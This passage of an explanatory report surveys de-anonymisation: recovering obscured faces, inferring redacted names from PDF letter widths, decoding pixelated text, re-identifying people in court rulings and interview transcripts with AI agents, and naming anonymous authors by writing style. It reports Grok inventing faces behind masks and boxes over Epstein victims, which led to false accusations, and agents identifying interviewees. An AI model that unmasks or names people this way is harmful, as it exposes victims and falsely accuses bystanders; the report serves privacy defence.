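A computer can do the same with less obvious clues. McPherson and colleagues describe a 2016 system by Oh and colleagues that identified people in social-media photos by their bodies and surroundings, comparing several pictures of the same person. Any other photo that shows the face helps the attacker, so blurring a guest's face in one wedding picture does little if somebody else has posted an unblurred photo of the same guest in the same green dress.

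Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, measured how identifiable people remain when only their faces change. For 50 video clips of people, they used images from the first 40% of each clip to search for the same person in the last 40% of the anonymised clips. Separate systems matched people by body and clothing, by face, and by gait (the way a person walks). A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

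| What the anonymised video contains | Body and clothing match | Face match | Gait match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unaltered | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Synthetic face on the real body | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole person replaced with a synthetic one | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |
| Whole person filled in with grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing the face defeated most face matching but had no effect on body matching. Blurring the entire person still left face matching at 68%. Filling the person in with solid grey was by far the most private option, but the gait system still did better than chance, presumably because the grey outline moves like the person.

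The body figures need some caution because both halves of each search came from the same clip, so the people were wearing the same clothes. A search across different days would be harder. The results also varied with the footage. In videos that the same researchers recorded in a Vienna museum with a camera mounted on glasses, the body system matched only 29.4% of people in the original recordings. It matched the same share after face replacement, so the new faces gave no protection there either.

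### Invented faces

Many people now encounter "unblurring" as something an AI chatbot does on request, which usually works differently from the attacks above. An image generator has learned from many pictures what faces look like, and it fills the covered area with a face that suits the pose, lighting and visible hair. The result can be sharp and convincing, but a solid box keeps no information about the face underneath, so the generator has produced only one of many faces that could fit.

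On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos didn't show the officer's face, so X users asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to remove the mask. Grok returned pictures of a bare-faced man, which spread along with a name. NPR could not establish where the name came from (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). At least two real men had that name, and neither was involved in the shooting. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which issued a statement that the officer had no connection with the newspaper.

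The other owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, reports that Meta removed the shop owner's personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, and that he looked somewhat like the man in the generated pictures. The resemblance was a coincidence, but not a very strange one, because a face designed to look plausible will resemble many people.

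The mask hid the officer's face, but journalists identified the officer through an earlier incident. Officials had said publicly that a car had dragged the same officer during that incident, and the details matched a court filing that gave a name.

Three weeks later, the US Justice Department released more than three million pages of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Black boxes covered the faces of many women and children in the photos, because the law behind the release required the department to hide victims' identities. Users again asked Grok to uncover them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026), Bellingcat reported on 10 February that it had found 31 requests made between 30 January and 5 February, and that Grok had generated an image in response to 27 of them. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found one such request with more than 17.6 million views.

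Bellingcat's research director, Giancarlo Fiorella, said in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026) that Grok "has no way of knowing" what a box hides and guesses from other clues in the picture. Landymore's *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files* reports that Bellingcat found some of the results believable and others "comically bad". After Bellingcat contacted X, Grok ignored 14 of 16 requests to uncover faces, which shows that a developer can block most such requests when it chooses to.

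Other tools also invent details. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, examined a picture of another fatal shooting in Minneapolis that someone had altered with Google's Gemini. The altered picture showed the victim holding a handgun, though videos showed a phone, and one of the officers had no head. Unlike a missing head, a wrong face on an unknown person doesn't reveal that a picture is forged.

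AI restoration can recover a person's likeness as well as invent one. Revelio's input was a blurred face, which still contains information about the person, and its output was often close enough to identify them. A chatbot guessing at a face behind a box has no comparable information. Someone who sees only the finished picture can't tell whether the face was recovered or invented.

In *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files*, Lee (2026) used facial recognition on the same release for the investigative site Decoherence Media. About 170 of the people identified had not appeared in earlier reporting. The software matched visible faces to real people, but it could not match faces covered by boxes.

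### True and false identification

Obscured faces can lead to two separate harms. One is that somebody correctly identifies the person in the picture. McPherson and colleagues give the examples of news photos of police officers with pixelated faces on a drugs raid, and of a trafficking victim in India with a blurred face. The officers and the victim could suffer retaliation if they were identified.

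The other harm is misidentification. This happened to the gun-shop owner, who wasn't in the picture and had no say in how anyone covered the officer's face. Better covering doesn't prevent it. Nobody can recover a face from behind a solid box, but a generator can still invent one, and people who want a name may not care about the difference. False identification can also hurt the person behind the box. DW warns that invented faces create false leads and risk harming Epstein's victims further.

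Recognition attacks can cause both. In the test with 530 celebrities, the network's top guess was wrong for 42% of the pixelated photos, and each wrong guess was a real person's name.

### What still hides a face

A solid box is the safest way to hide the face itself. This can be proved, which is rare in this field. If every face becomes the same block of colour, no present or future model can recover the original from that block. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), a system for editing portraits with online AI tools, relies on the same argument. It covers the face before the picture leaves the user's device, and it uses a mask instead of blur because models can often recover facial traits from a blurred image.

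Boxes are ugly, but they spoil photos for other uses less than critics usually claim. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained image classifiers on photos with different kinds of covering and found little loss of usefulness. A classifier trained on untouched photos scored 75.9% on a standard test, compared with 75.1% for one trained on boxed faces and 75.0% for one trained on blurred faces. Boxes did more harm than blur in a test of estimating people's poses, where one score fell by 2.5 points with boxes and 1.8 with blur. Even so, an organisation that releases a photo dataset for training has little reason to choose blur over boxes.

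The proof applies only to the pixels under the box. Hair, clothes and the room remain visible, and in a video a single frame without the box exposes the face. Automatic tools also have to find each face before they can hide it. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of obscuring faces and found that some failed to process a significant number of photos, especially those of Asian women and Black men. The study traced these failures to weak face detection, so a box drawn by the same detector would miss the same faces. Someone therefore needs to check the results by eye.

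A synthetic replacement face suits cases where a box would ruin the picture, such as a documentary interview. In Chen and colleagues' videos, replacing only the face reduced face matching from 98.4% to 22.4%, and replacing the whole person reduced it to 4.9%. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues found that the same face-replacement tool, DeepPrivacy2, did well on privacy, image quality and usefulness. Fawkes, which alters photos too slightly for people to notice, did poorly even at its stronger settings.

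The protection depends on how the tool makes the new face. DeepPrivacy2's predecessor deletes the face and generates another in the empty space, so the new face hides the original as a solid box would. Chen and colleagues tested what happens without the deletion by giving their generator the original museum video instead of a version with the people greyed out. Body matching rose from 12.2% to 23.3% because the real person's appearance leaked into the synthetic one.

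Some tools use a numerical summary of the original face to guide the new one, which can leave traces that an attacker could use to reconstruct the original. *HYDRO* (2026) adds random noise to the finished face to destroy these traces and then cleans up the image. Other tools are designed to be reversible. The system in *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) can restore the original from the anonymised picture and a secret key. That may be useful to an archive or a court, but the person stays anonymous only as long as the key stays secret. Anyone choosing a tool for a witness or an abuse survivor should find out whether the original face can be recovered.

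A synthetic face also needs a visible label. Without one, viewers may mistake it for the person's real face and search for someone who matches it, as they did in Minneapolis.

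## Redacted documents and interview transcripts

A solid box hides a face completely, but it hides less when it covers a name in a document. The box is usually as wide as the name, and the surrounding text may describe the person well enough for a reader to identify them.

Some redactions fail without any inference. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) examined 11 popular tools for redacting PDFs and found that two left the text in the file under the black box. They also found 6,541 names still under boxes in US court documents. The attacks in this section work even when the editor has deleted the text.

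### The width of the gap

In most fonts, letters have different widths. In the version of Times New Roman that Microsoft Word uses, an *i* is 569 units wide, an *a* is 909 and an *m* is 1,593. When a redaction tool deletes a name, it usually leaves a gap of the same width so that the rest of the line stays in place. An attacker with a list of possible names can add up the letter widths in each one and rule out those that don't fit the gap.

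Suppose a report accuses an employee whose surname is under a box, and seven people work in the office:

| Surname | Widths of the letters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1,139 + 683 + 569 + 909 + 909 | 4,209 |
| Clark | 1,366 + 569 + 909 + 683 + 1,024 | 4,551 |
| Davis | 1,479 + 909 + 1,024 + 569 + 797 | 4,778 |
| Baker | 1,366 + 909 + 1,024 + 909 + 683 | 4,891 |
| Evans | 1,251 + 1,024 + 909 + 1,024 + 797 | 5,005 |
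| Lewis | 1,251 + 909 + 1,479 + 569 + 797 | 5,005 |
| Moore | 1,821 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 683 + 909 | 5,461 |

Only Evans and Lewis fit a gap of 5,005 units, although all seven names have five letters. In a font like Courier, which gives every letter the same width, all seven would fit the same gap.

If a PDF was made in Word, an attacker can sometimes tell whether the name under a redaction box is Evans or Lewis. Word lays out text using letter widths that differ slightly from those in the font file. When it saves a PDF, it keeps a running total of the difference along each line and shifts a letter slightly whenever the total gets too large. These shifts are too small to see, but the ones to the right of the box depend on the letters under it, and many redaction tools leave them in the file.

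Bland and colleagues measured the leak in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. A typical Word document leaks about 13 bits about a surname, enough to single out one person among about 8,000. In simulated redactions of text in 10-point Calibri, Word's default font for years, the best guess at a surname was right about 81% of the time, compared with 59% in Times New Roman.

The attack did much worse on real documents, where the researchers couldn't assume that the hidden name was on their list. They found 769 vulnerable redactions in two collections of US government documents and compared them with about seven million possible names. Only three redactions matched exactly one name, and more than half matched none. In the larger collection, the median number of matching names was 494. The researchers estimate that in about 17% of cases the tool returned matching names when the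 right one wasn't on the list, so an attacker would have suspected only the wrong people.

The risk that someone can recover a redacted name depends mostly on how many names are possible. A redaction gap that fits 494 American names may fit the name of only one member of Congress.

The most secure fix is to change the name in the original document to something like "REDACTED" before making the PDF, as the US National Security Agency recommends. The reader loses nothing, but legal rules sometimes forbid changing anything outside the redaction. An editor who can't alter the text can black out the whole line, which also hides the harmless words on it. Turning the page into an image helps only partly. In one test on 235,560 names, it reduced the number of distinguishable widths from 2,017 to 252. It also makes the page unsearchable unless somebody runs text recognition on it afterwards.

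### Pixelated text

Some people pixelate text instead of covering it. According to Bland and colleagues, Hill and colleagues recovered pixelated and blurred text with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a hidden sequence (the letters) from a visible one (the blocks). Hill's team published the method in 2016.

As with faces, an attacker can identify pixelated text without restoring the original, by pixelating each possible character in the same font and size and comparing the results with the pixelated text. Text is easier to match than faces because a character looks the same every time in a given font, while a face varies from photo to photo.

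The attacker can also work through the text one character at a time. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, but testing ten digits in each of eight positions takes only 80 comparisons. A block often covers parts of two neighbouring characters, so the attacker uses the Markov model to find a sequence in which neighbouring characters are consistent with each other.

Pixelation is a worse choice than a box, most clearly for numbers. Digits nearly always have the same width, so a box over a deleted account number reveals only how many digits it has, while pixelation leaves a different pattern for a 1 than for an 8. Pixelation has no advantage to offset this, since the reader can't read the number either way.

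### Court decisions

European courts publish rulings so that the public can see how judges apply the law. They replace people's names with initials or roles, but a ruling makes no sense without the facts of the case, and those facts can identify someone even when the name is perfectly hidden. In Switzerland, over about a decade, at least 18 convicted people asked to change their names after being re-identified.

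People can undo this kind of anonymisation without AI. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, gave 54 law students 50 German rulings and up to 35 minutes for each attempt. The rulings contained 484 hidden names, places, dates and other details. The students were fairly confident that they had uncovered 184 of them, and the researchers used public evidence to confirm 120, about a quarter of the total. Each attempt cost about €7.

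More than half of the confirmed answers came from facts that the court had left in. For example, an athlete's name is easy to find if the ruling says that they came fifth in a named tournament. Other answers came from a higher or lower court's ruling in the same case, which had hidden different details. Real initials protected people least, making up 23% of the students' opportunities but 45% of the confirmed successes. Some German courts still dismiss complaints about poor anonymisation on the ground that initials are enough.

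Language models did much worse than the students in an early test. For *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knew the real names and could check promising guesses. Without web access, the models correctly named one person across 7,673 rulings. The researchers tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, and it answered that the person's name was not in the text.

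The researchers then took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand. They mixed news articles about those cases with 1,000 unrelated ones, used software to retrieve the most relevant passages and gave these to the models. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, although it gave a full name for only one. This shows that the model could combine scattered facts once it had them. But a real attacker would face a much harder search, because the researchers had used details such as the person's name to collect the articles.

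*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites this work as evidence that the risk is low for well-anonymised Swiss rulings. That was a fair reading of the first experiment, but the models dated from 2023 and couldn't search for the news articles themselves, whereas current agents can.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a system that searches a collection of background documents and uses what it finds to fill in the blanks in a masked text. They report that it recovered up to 80% of the blanks in Wikipedia biographies, but only when the original biography was among the documents searched. On rulings from the European Court of Human Rights, with only other background material available, it filled in about 11% of the blanks exactly.

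The researchers also had a model rank the 127 people in the test cases by how likely each was to be the subject of a given ruling. The right person was in the top ten for 28% of the rulings when the model had only the masked text, and for 32% to 33% after the system had filled in the blanks. The rise was small because the system mostly recovered places, dates and numbers, and rarely a direct identifier. Both language models in the study were small by current standards, so an attacker with a stronger model might do better.

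### Anthropic's interviews

An interview can reveal more than a ruling because the speaker is not limited to the relevant facts. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI system had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The interviewer first asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, then asked follow-up questions.

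Those answers let Li, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, match 6 of 24 transcripts to publications. A model had first picked out the 24 that discussed published work, and an AI agent rated its confidence in each match. Li checked by hand the seven transcripts whose matches got the highest rating. Li didn't count the seventh because the project was probably still under review at a journal or conference, although the agent had found earlier papers by a very similar team. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

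Some of the six matched publications were theses with a single author, which identified the speaker, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Even narrowing the speaker down to five people could do harm, because some participants criticised their colleagues, admitted doubts about their own technical skills or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists from the same collection. It named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the named person's academic profile. The agent refused or declined to name anyone for the remaining 22. Nine out of 33 is 27%, close to Li's 25%, so the second attack found more people mainly because it tried more transcripts. Anthropic has not published the participants' names,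 so neither result is certain, and even a match with no contradictions could be wrong.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts. On a first pass, the agent reported a confident match for 124, but in 60 of those it had found Anthropic's dataset online. The researchers repeated the promising searches and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the transcripts. Repeating searches removes one-off guesses but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

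### A test with known identities

To find out how often such attacks are right, Wen and Li needed transcripts from people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and linked to pages about themselves. A model collected facts about each person from those pages and used them to write a fictional interview about AI at work. The researchers removed the names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell the fictional interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

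The researchers then told 15 model configurations to identify the speakers, each configuration being a model with particular settings, such as how long it reasons and whether it can search the web. The five best included the right name among their suggestions for 47.0% to 48.3% of the transcripts. A model could suggest several people for one transcript, so many of the names were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with web access, between 18% and 45% of all suggestions were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those the model had marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

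Every model tested both with and without web search did better with it, but much of the risk remained without it. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still identified 15% to 28% of the speakers using only what they had learned in training. For 184 transcripts, one of these models, Kimi K3, included the right name in a search query before any result could have revealed it. Without web access, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of those 184 people, but only 25% of the people whose names it had first seen in search results.

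The hard part was finding a page that named the speaker. Even the best configuration found one for only 53% of the transcripts. When the speaker's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the model identified the speaker 91% of the time.

These rates don't apply to the general public, because everyone in the test had a public profile and had chosen to discuss it online. The researchers blocked r/IAmA from the search results, but they couldn't remove it from what the models had already learned. Results also varied widely by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the average configuration identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's position, research field and publications are listed online and together describe one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with the rest of the cast. The scientists in Anthropic's collection are therefore more exposed than most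 others in it.

### Masked names and false details

Data holders usually protect text with entity masking, in which software automatically replaces names, places and organisations with placeholders. Wen and Li tested this and several alternatives on 143 transcripts whose subjects at least one of 12 configurations had identified:

| Protection | Average success of 12 configurations | Success of the best one | Share of characters changed |
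|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Entity masking | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
| Entity masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% | 1.50% |
| Removing passages that a trained model picked out | 35.1% | 55.9% | 2.64% |
| Replacing details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% | 0% |

After entity masking, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the 143 transcripts. The share across all 822 transcripts would be lower, because the sample excluded speakers whom all 12 configurations had missed. Kimi K3 alone also identified 85.3%, so either the other 11 configurations identified nobody it had missed, or the combined figure is too low.

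Entity masking barely reduces a document's usefulness to readers, but it also does little to protect privacy, because it targets names and leaves in identifying details such as six years spent filming the last family on a lighthouse island.

Wen and Li studied what the attackers had searched for and trained a small model to mark such passages in new transcripts. Removing the marked passages cut the attacks' average success rate by more than half and changed less than 3% of the characters. But the most identifying passages in an interview are often the most informative, so readers may lose a larger share of the information than of the text. The researchers tested the method only on the same kind of transcripts they had trained it on.

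Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well, and it prevented every configuration from identifying the right person in 44 of the 143 transcripts. In several other cases, reasoning models detected contradictions among the details, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

False details make a document the least useful to readers, who can't tell which statements are true. A researcher who compared the interviews by job or region could get wrong results without knowing it, and a court could hardly publish a ruling with invented facts. False details may also point to an uninvolved person, and Wen and Li warn that this shifts the harm instead of removing it.

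### Telling the model to protect privacy

The instruction to protect privacy had the lowest average success rate in the table, but models responded to it very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody. GPT-5 Mini at its lowest setting identified 58.0% of the speakers with the instruction and 61.5% without it.

Some models that withheld the name had already found it. Across the 12 configurations, the speaker's name appeared in the search results in 44% of attempts, down from 77% without the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name, but its searches had found it for 62% of transcripts. Among answers that named nobody, 58% still described the person. One answer withheld a research fellow's name but gave the person's field, two institutions and an unusual type of post, which was enough for a reader to search for the person.

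The instruction affects the answer more than the search because the model writes the answer last. The model often has to look something up before it is clear that the result will identify someone, and by then the name is in its working material. The test design may also explain part of the effect, since the researchers required most of the models to run at least one search per transcript. The three models that could skip searching found the name in 26% to 33% of attempts, although GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting found it in only 18% even though it had to search.

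A data holder also cannot rely on the instruction, because it has to be in the attacker's model. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Attacking the text before release

A data holder can instead run an inference attack on the text first, then rewrite the passages it relies on. Staab, Vero and colleagues developed this method, called adversarial anonymisation, in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model reads the text and tries to infer private facts such as the author's age or location. Another rewrites the passages that gave those facts away, and the first tries again. For example, the first model might infer a city from "I cycle past the cathedral to the harbour lab", and the second would change it to "I cycle to the lab".

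In tests with 13 models, the method hid more than commercial anonymisation tools did and kept the text more useful. In a study of 50 people, most preferred the texts the models had anonymised.

The best models usually run on another company's computers, so a data holder that uses one for this method must send that company the text it wants to protect. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop with small models that fit on an ordinary computer. These models often reported clues that weren't there, and the rewriter kept deleting harmless material in response until a lively personal story had become a vague summary.

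The researchers describe the problem as a ratio. Let ΔC be the amount of meaning that a rewrite loses and ΔP the fall in the attacker's success rate. The price of the extra privacy is then:

price = ΔC / ΔP

Suppose the first rewrite lowers the attacker's success from 60% to 40% and a score for preserved meaning from 0.90 to 0.85. The ratio of lost meaning to the drop in the attacker's success (ΔP) is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. If the next rewrite lowers the attacker's success only to 39% but the meaning score to 0.70, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.01 = 15. When a rewrite removes a clue that doesn't actually help the attacker, ΔP is close to zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

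Their solution adds a third model that checks each reported clue and ignores those that seem invented or trivial. The loop stops when no real clues are left. This balanced privacy and meaning better than the other methods they tested. *GRASP* (2026) instead trains one small model to attack the text, rewrite it and judge how much of the meaning remains.

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 texts and checked which ones survived redaction by AI models. More advanced models could remove more of the sensitive facts, but they still struggled to keep the others.

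The protection is also limited by the strength of the attacker in the loop. Wen and Li point out that earlier tests of these defences used attackers that couldn't search the web. A description of a research project may reveal nothing to a model without web access, but an agent with a search engine can use it to find the paper. A data holder should therefore test with the strongest searching agent available.

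Courts could do a simple version of this without AI. Deuber and colleagues suggest that staff work in pairs, with one person anonymising a ruling and the other briefly trying to re-identify the people in it. They also recommend removing the name along with other facts that point to a person, such as the tournament in the athlete's case. But some of these facts have to stay because readers need them to understand the decision. A malpractice ruling, for example, may depend on whether the doctor was a specialist.

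### Withholding the text

Data holders can protect people most reliably by not publishing the text. Over the last decade, German courts put only 2.3% of their decisions on free official websites, according to Deuber and colleagues. Withholding the rest protects the people in them from strangers online, but it also keeps the public from seeing how judges decide most cases.

Some holders may be able to give limited access instead. Wen and Li have not released their interviews or the interviewees' names, and are designing a service on which other researchers could run tests under supervision. Outsiders could then check the results without downloading the transcripts, but they would depend on the service staying open and could run only the tests it allowed.

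Withholding text works best before it is published. Li contacted Anthropic the day after it released the interviews and asked the company to take them down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer's script for the general workforce had promised that nothing would be "personally attributed" to the speaker. Anthropic clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description, but the transcripts were still online on 8 January 2026.

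## Recognising an anonymous author from the text alone

A text still shows its author's writing habits after an editor has removed every identifying detail. Stylometry identifies authors by measuring those habits. It took its modern form in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used it to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays arguing for the US Constitution. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) noted that better methods make it easier to verify who wrote a text and harder to write anonymously.

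### Counting habits

The writing habits most useful for identifying an author are ones that people rarely think about. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Punctuation and sentence length also vary from writer to writer.

Suppose an anonymous post criticises a company, and two employees have blogs under their own names:

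| Habit | Anonymous post | Employee A | Employee B | Typical spread across writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because" per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Words per sentence | 14 | 16 | 23 | 4 |

Dividing each gap by the typical spread puts the three habits on the same scale. Employee A's gaps become 0.25, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.32. Employee B's become 1.75, 3 and 2.25, which average 2.33. A is the closer match, but A would also come out closer if a third employee with no blog had written the post. This calculation is a small version of Burrows' Delta.

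One writing habit usually provides less than one bit of information, which isn't enough to halve the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a program needs many habits and enough text to measure them. For example, someone who uses "because" twice in every 1,000 words won't use it at all in about four out of five 100-word comments.

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) used 100,000 blogs, whereas earlier work based purely on style had stopped at about 300 authors. The program turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, including how often words in capitals appeared, how many words occurred only once and how the sentences were built. The only individual words it counted were function words, such as "the" and "since", so that the topic wouldn't give the author away. The researchers withheld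 three posts from a blog and had the program rank all the blogs by how well they matched those posts. The right blog came first 20% of the time and was among the top 20 in 35% of cases. When the program answered only if it was confident, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only 10% of the authors, half as many as before. When the only sample was a different blog by the same person, the top guess was right about 12% of the time.

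Those results were alarming in 2012, but the attacker needed a list of candidates that included the author, writing samples from everyone on it, and several posts' worth of anonymous text.

### One text and no list of suspects

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it published with the author's name or username. A model can use what it retains from this text to identify an anonymous author without being given a list of suspects or samples of their writing.

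In April 2026, several writers tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could identify them from their writing. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, whom the model named from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from as few as 124 words of a eulogy. Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model named Piper from a political column, a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier.

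McArdle and Piper have published a great deal under their own names, so their tests don't show how often the method works on other people. Desai and colleagues measured that on 18,677 texts. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The model had no web search, list of candidates or writing samples. Its answers were right for these shares of the texts:

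| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 peer reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private peer reviews, by six people | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| New research papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
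| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| New signed peer reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the researchers allowed small differences such as a missing middle name. Fable 5.2 scored 50.2% when they required an exact match.

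Fable 5.2 named the user behind almost twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the table, did badly throughout. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) similarly found that other open-source models attributed texts poorly from a list of names alone and improved when they had samples or descriptions of each author's writing, so they still depend on such material, as stylometry did in 2012.

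Someone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could also use the conference's public list of reviewers. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Reviewers could keep their names off the list, and only 84.1% of the sampled reviews had a listed author. The model therefore named the right person for about nine out of ten reviews whose author was listed.

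On Reddit, Fable 5.2's success depended mostly on how much a person had posted. It named the user behind 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted in that forum during a 12-month period, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, 54% for those with 201 to 500 and 69% for those with more than 500. It also did much better in some forums than others, identifying who wrote 79% of the comments in r/cpp, which is about a programming language, but only 13% of those in r/AskAnthropology. All the comments had at least 200 words, so the rates would probably be lower for the short replies that make up much of Reddit.

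Reddit comments show a username, but people who use a second account for something private are still at risk, because a model that recognises their writing can connect that account to their main one. The main username still isn't a legal name, but attacks like those of Lermen and colleagues can then match the account to a person by searching for facts stated in its posts.

### Ruling out memorised answers

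These results would mean little if the texts had appeared with their authors' names in the models' training data. The unpublished ICML reviews are the strongest evidence that they hadn't. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and ran this part of the study alone, with approval from an ethics board. The other researchers never saw the reviews, and the AI companies received the text without the reviewers' names.

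All the texts in the four public sets appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model can't have trained on them. Fable 5.2 came out after the researchers had collected the texts. Its training data nominally ends in June 2026, but developers sometimes add newer material in later stages of training, so its scores on public texts are slightly less certain. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all did better on the private reviews than on the Reddit comments and stories, which is the opposite of what memorisation should produce.

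The researchers stripped bylines, email addresses, web links and reviewers' names from the texts. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model's output unexpectedly included the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. The researchers therefore ran the authorship tests through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), which passed on no account details. Anyone who tests a model on their own writing while logged in could be misled in the same way.

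### Who is exposed

To find out whom a model can recognise, Desai and colleagues gave it only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it had rated 3 and for none by people it had rated 0.

The rating predicted success better than more obvious measures. Given one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time, but the higher posting count only about 78% of the time. Among ICML reviewers, publication and citation counts were only weakly related to how often Fable 5.2 recognised them. Gemini 4 Argon's ratings also predicted which authors Opus 5.5 would identify, which suggests that the two models learned about many of the same people.

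The range is clearest in fiction, where Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, and 50% of stories by authors whose books had 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there. It named the author of all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

Mills uses such differences to argue, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, that most people needn't worry. Mills has blogged under a real name and kept a Tumblr account for over ten years, yet Claude failed to identify Mills from the full text of a recent post, even though it accidentally included the blog's title. Mills thinks models match a text to the most famous person who writes in a similar way. Piper's tests partly support this. When Piper tried messages from a friend with little public writing, Claude instead named two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper.

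Mills is right about people the models barely know, but models can recognise people who aren't famous. The Reddit users Fable 5.2 named most often had simply posted hundreds of times in one forum. Mills tested Opus 4.7, and several stronger models have come out since.

Authors who are only slightly familiar to a model are also becoming easier to identify. Desai and colleagues varied how much reasoning a model did before it answered. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so these figures are imprecise, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also improved most on slightly familiar accounts. For accounts that Fable 5.2 had rated as unfamiliar, its accuracy was 8% at the highest setting and zero at all others.

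The case of Piper's friends suggests another risk for people with little public writing. When the model can't recognise them, it may name someone close to them instead, and anyone who acts on the answer will accuse the wrong person, but one with a believable connection to the text.

### What a confident answer is worth

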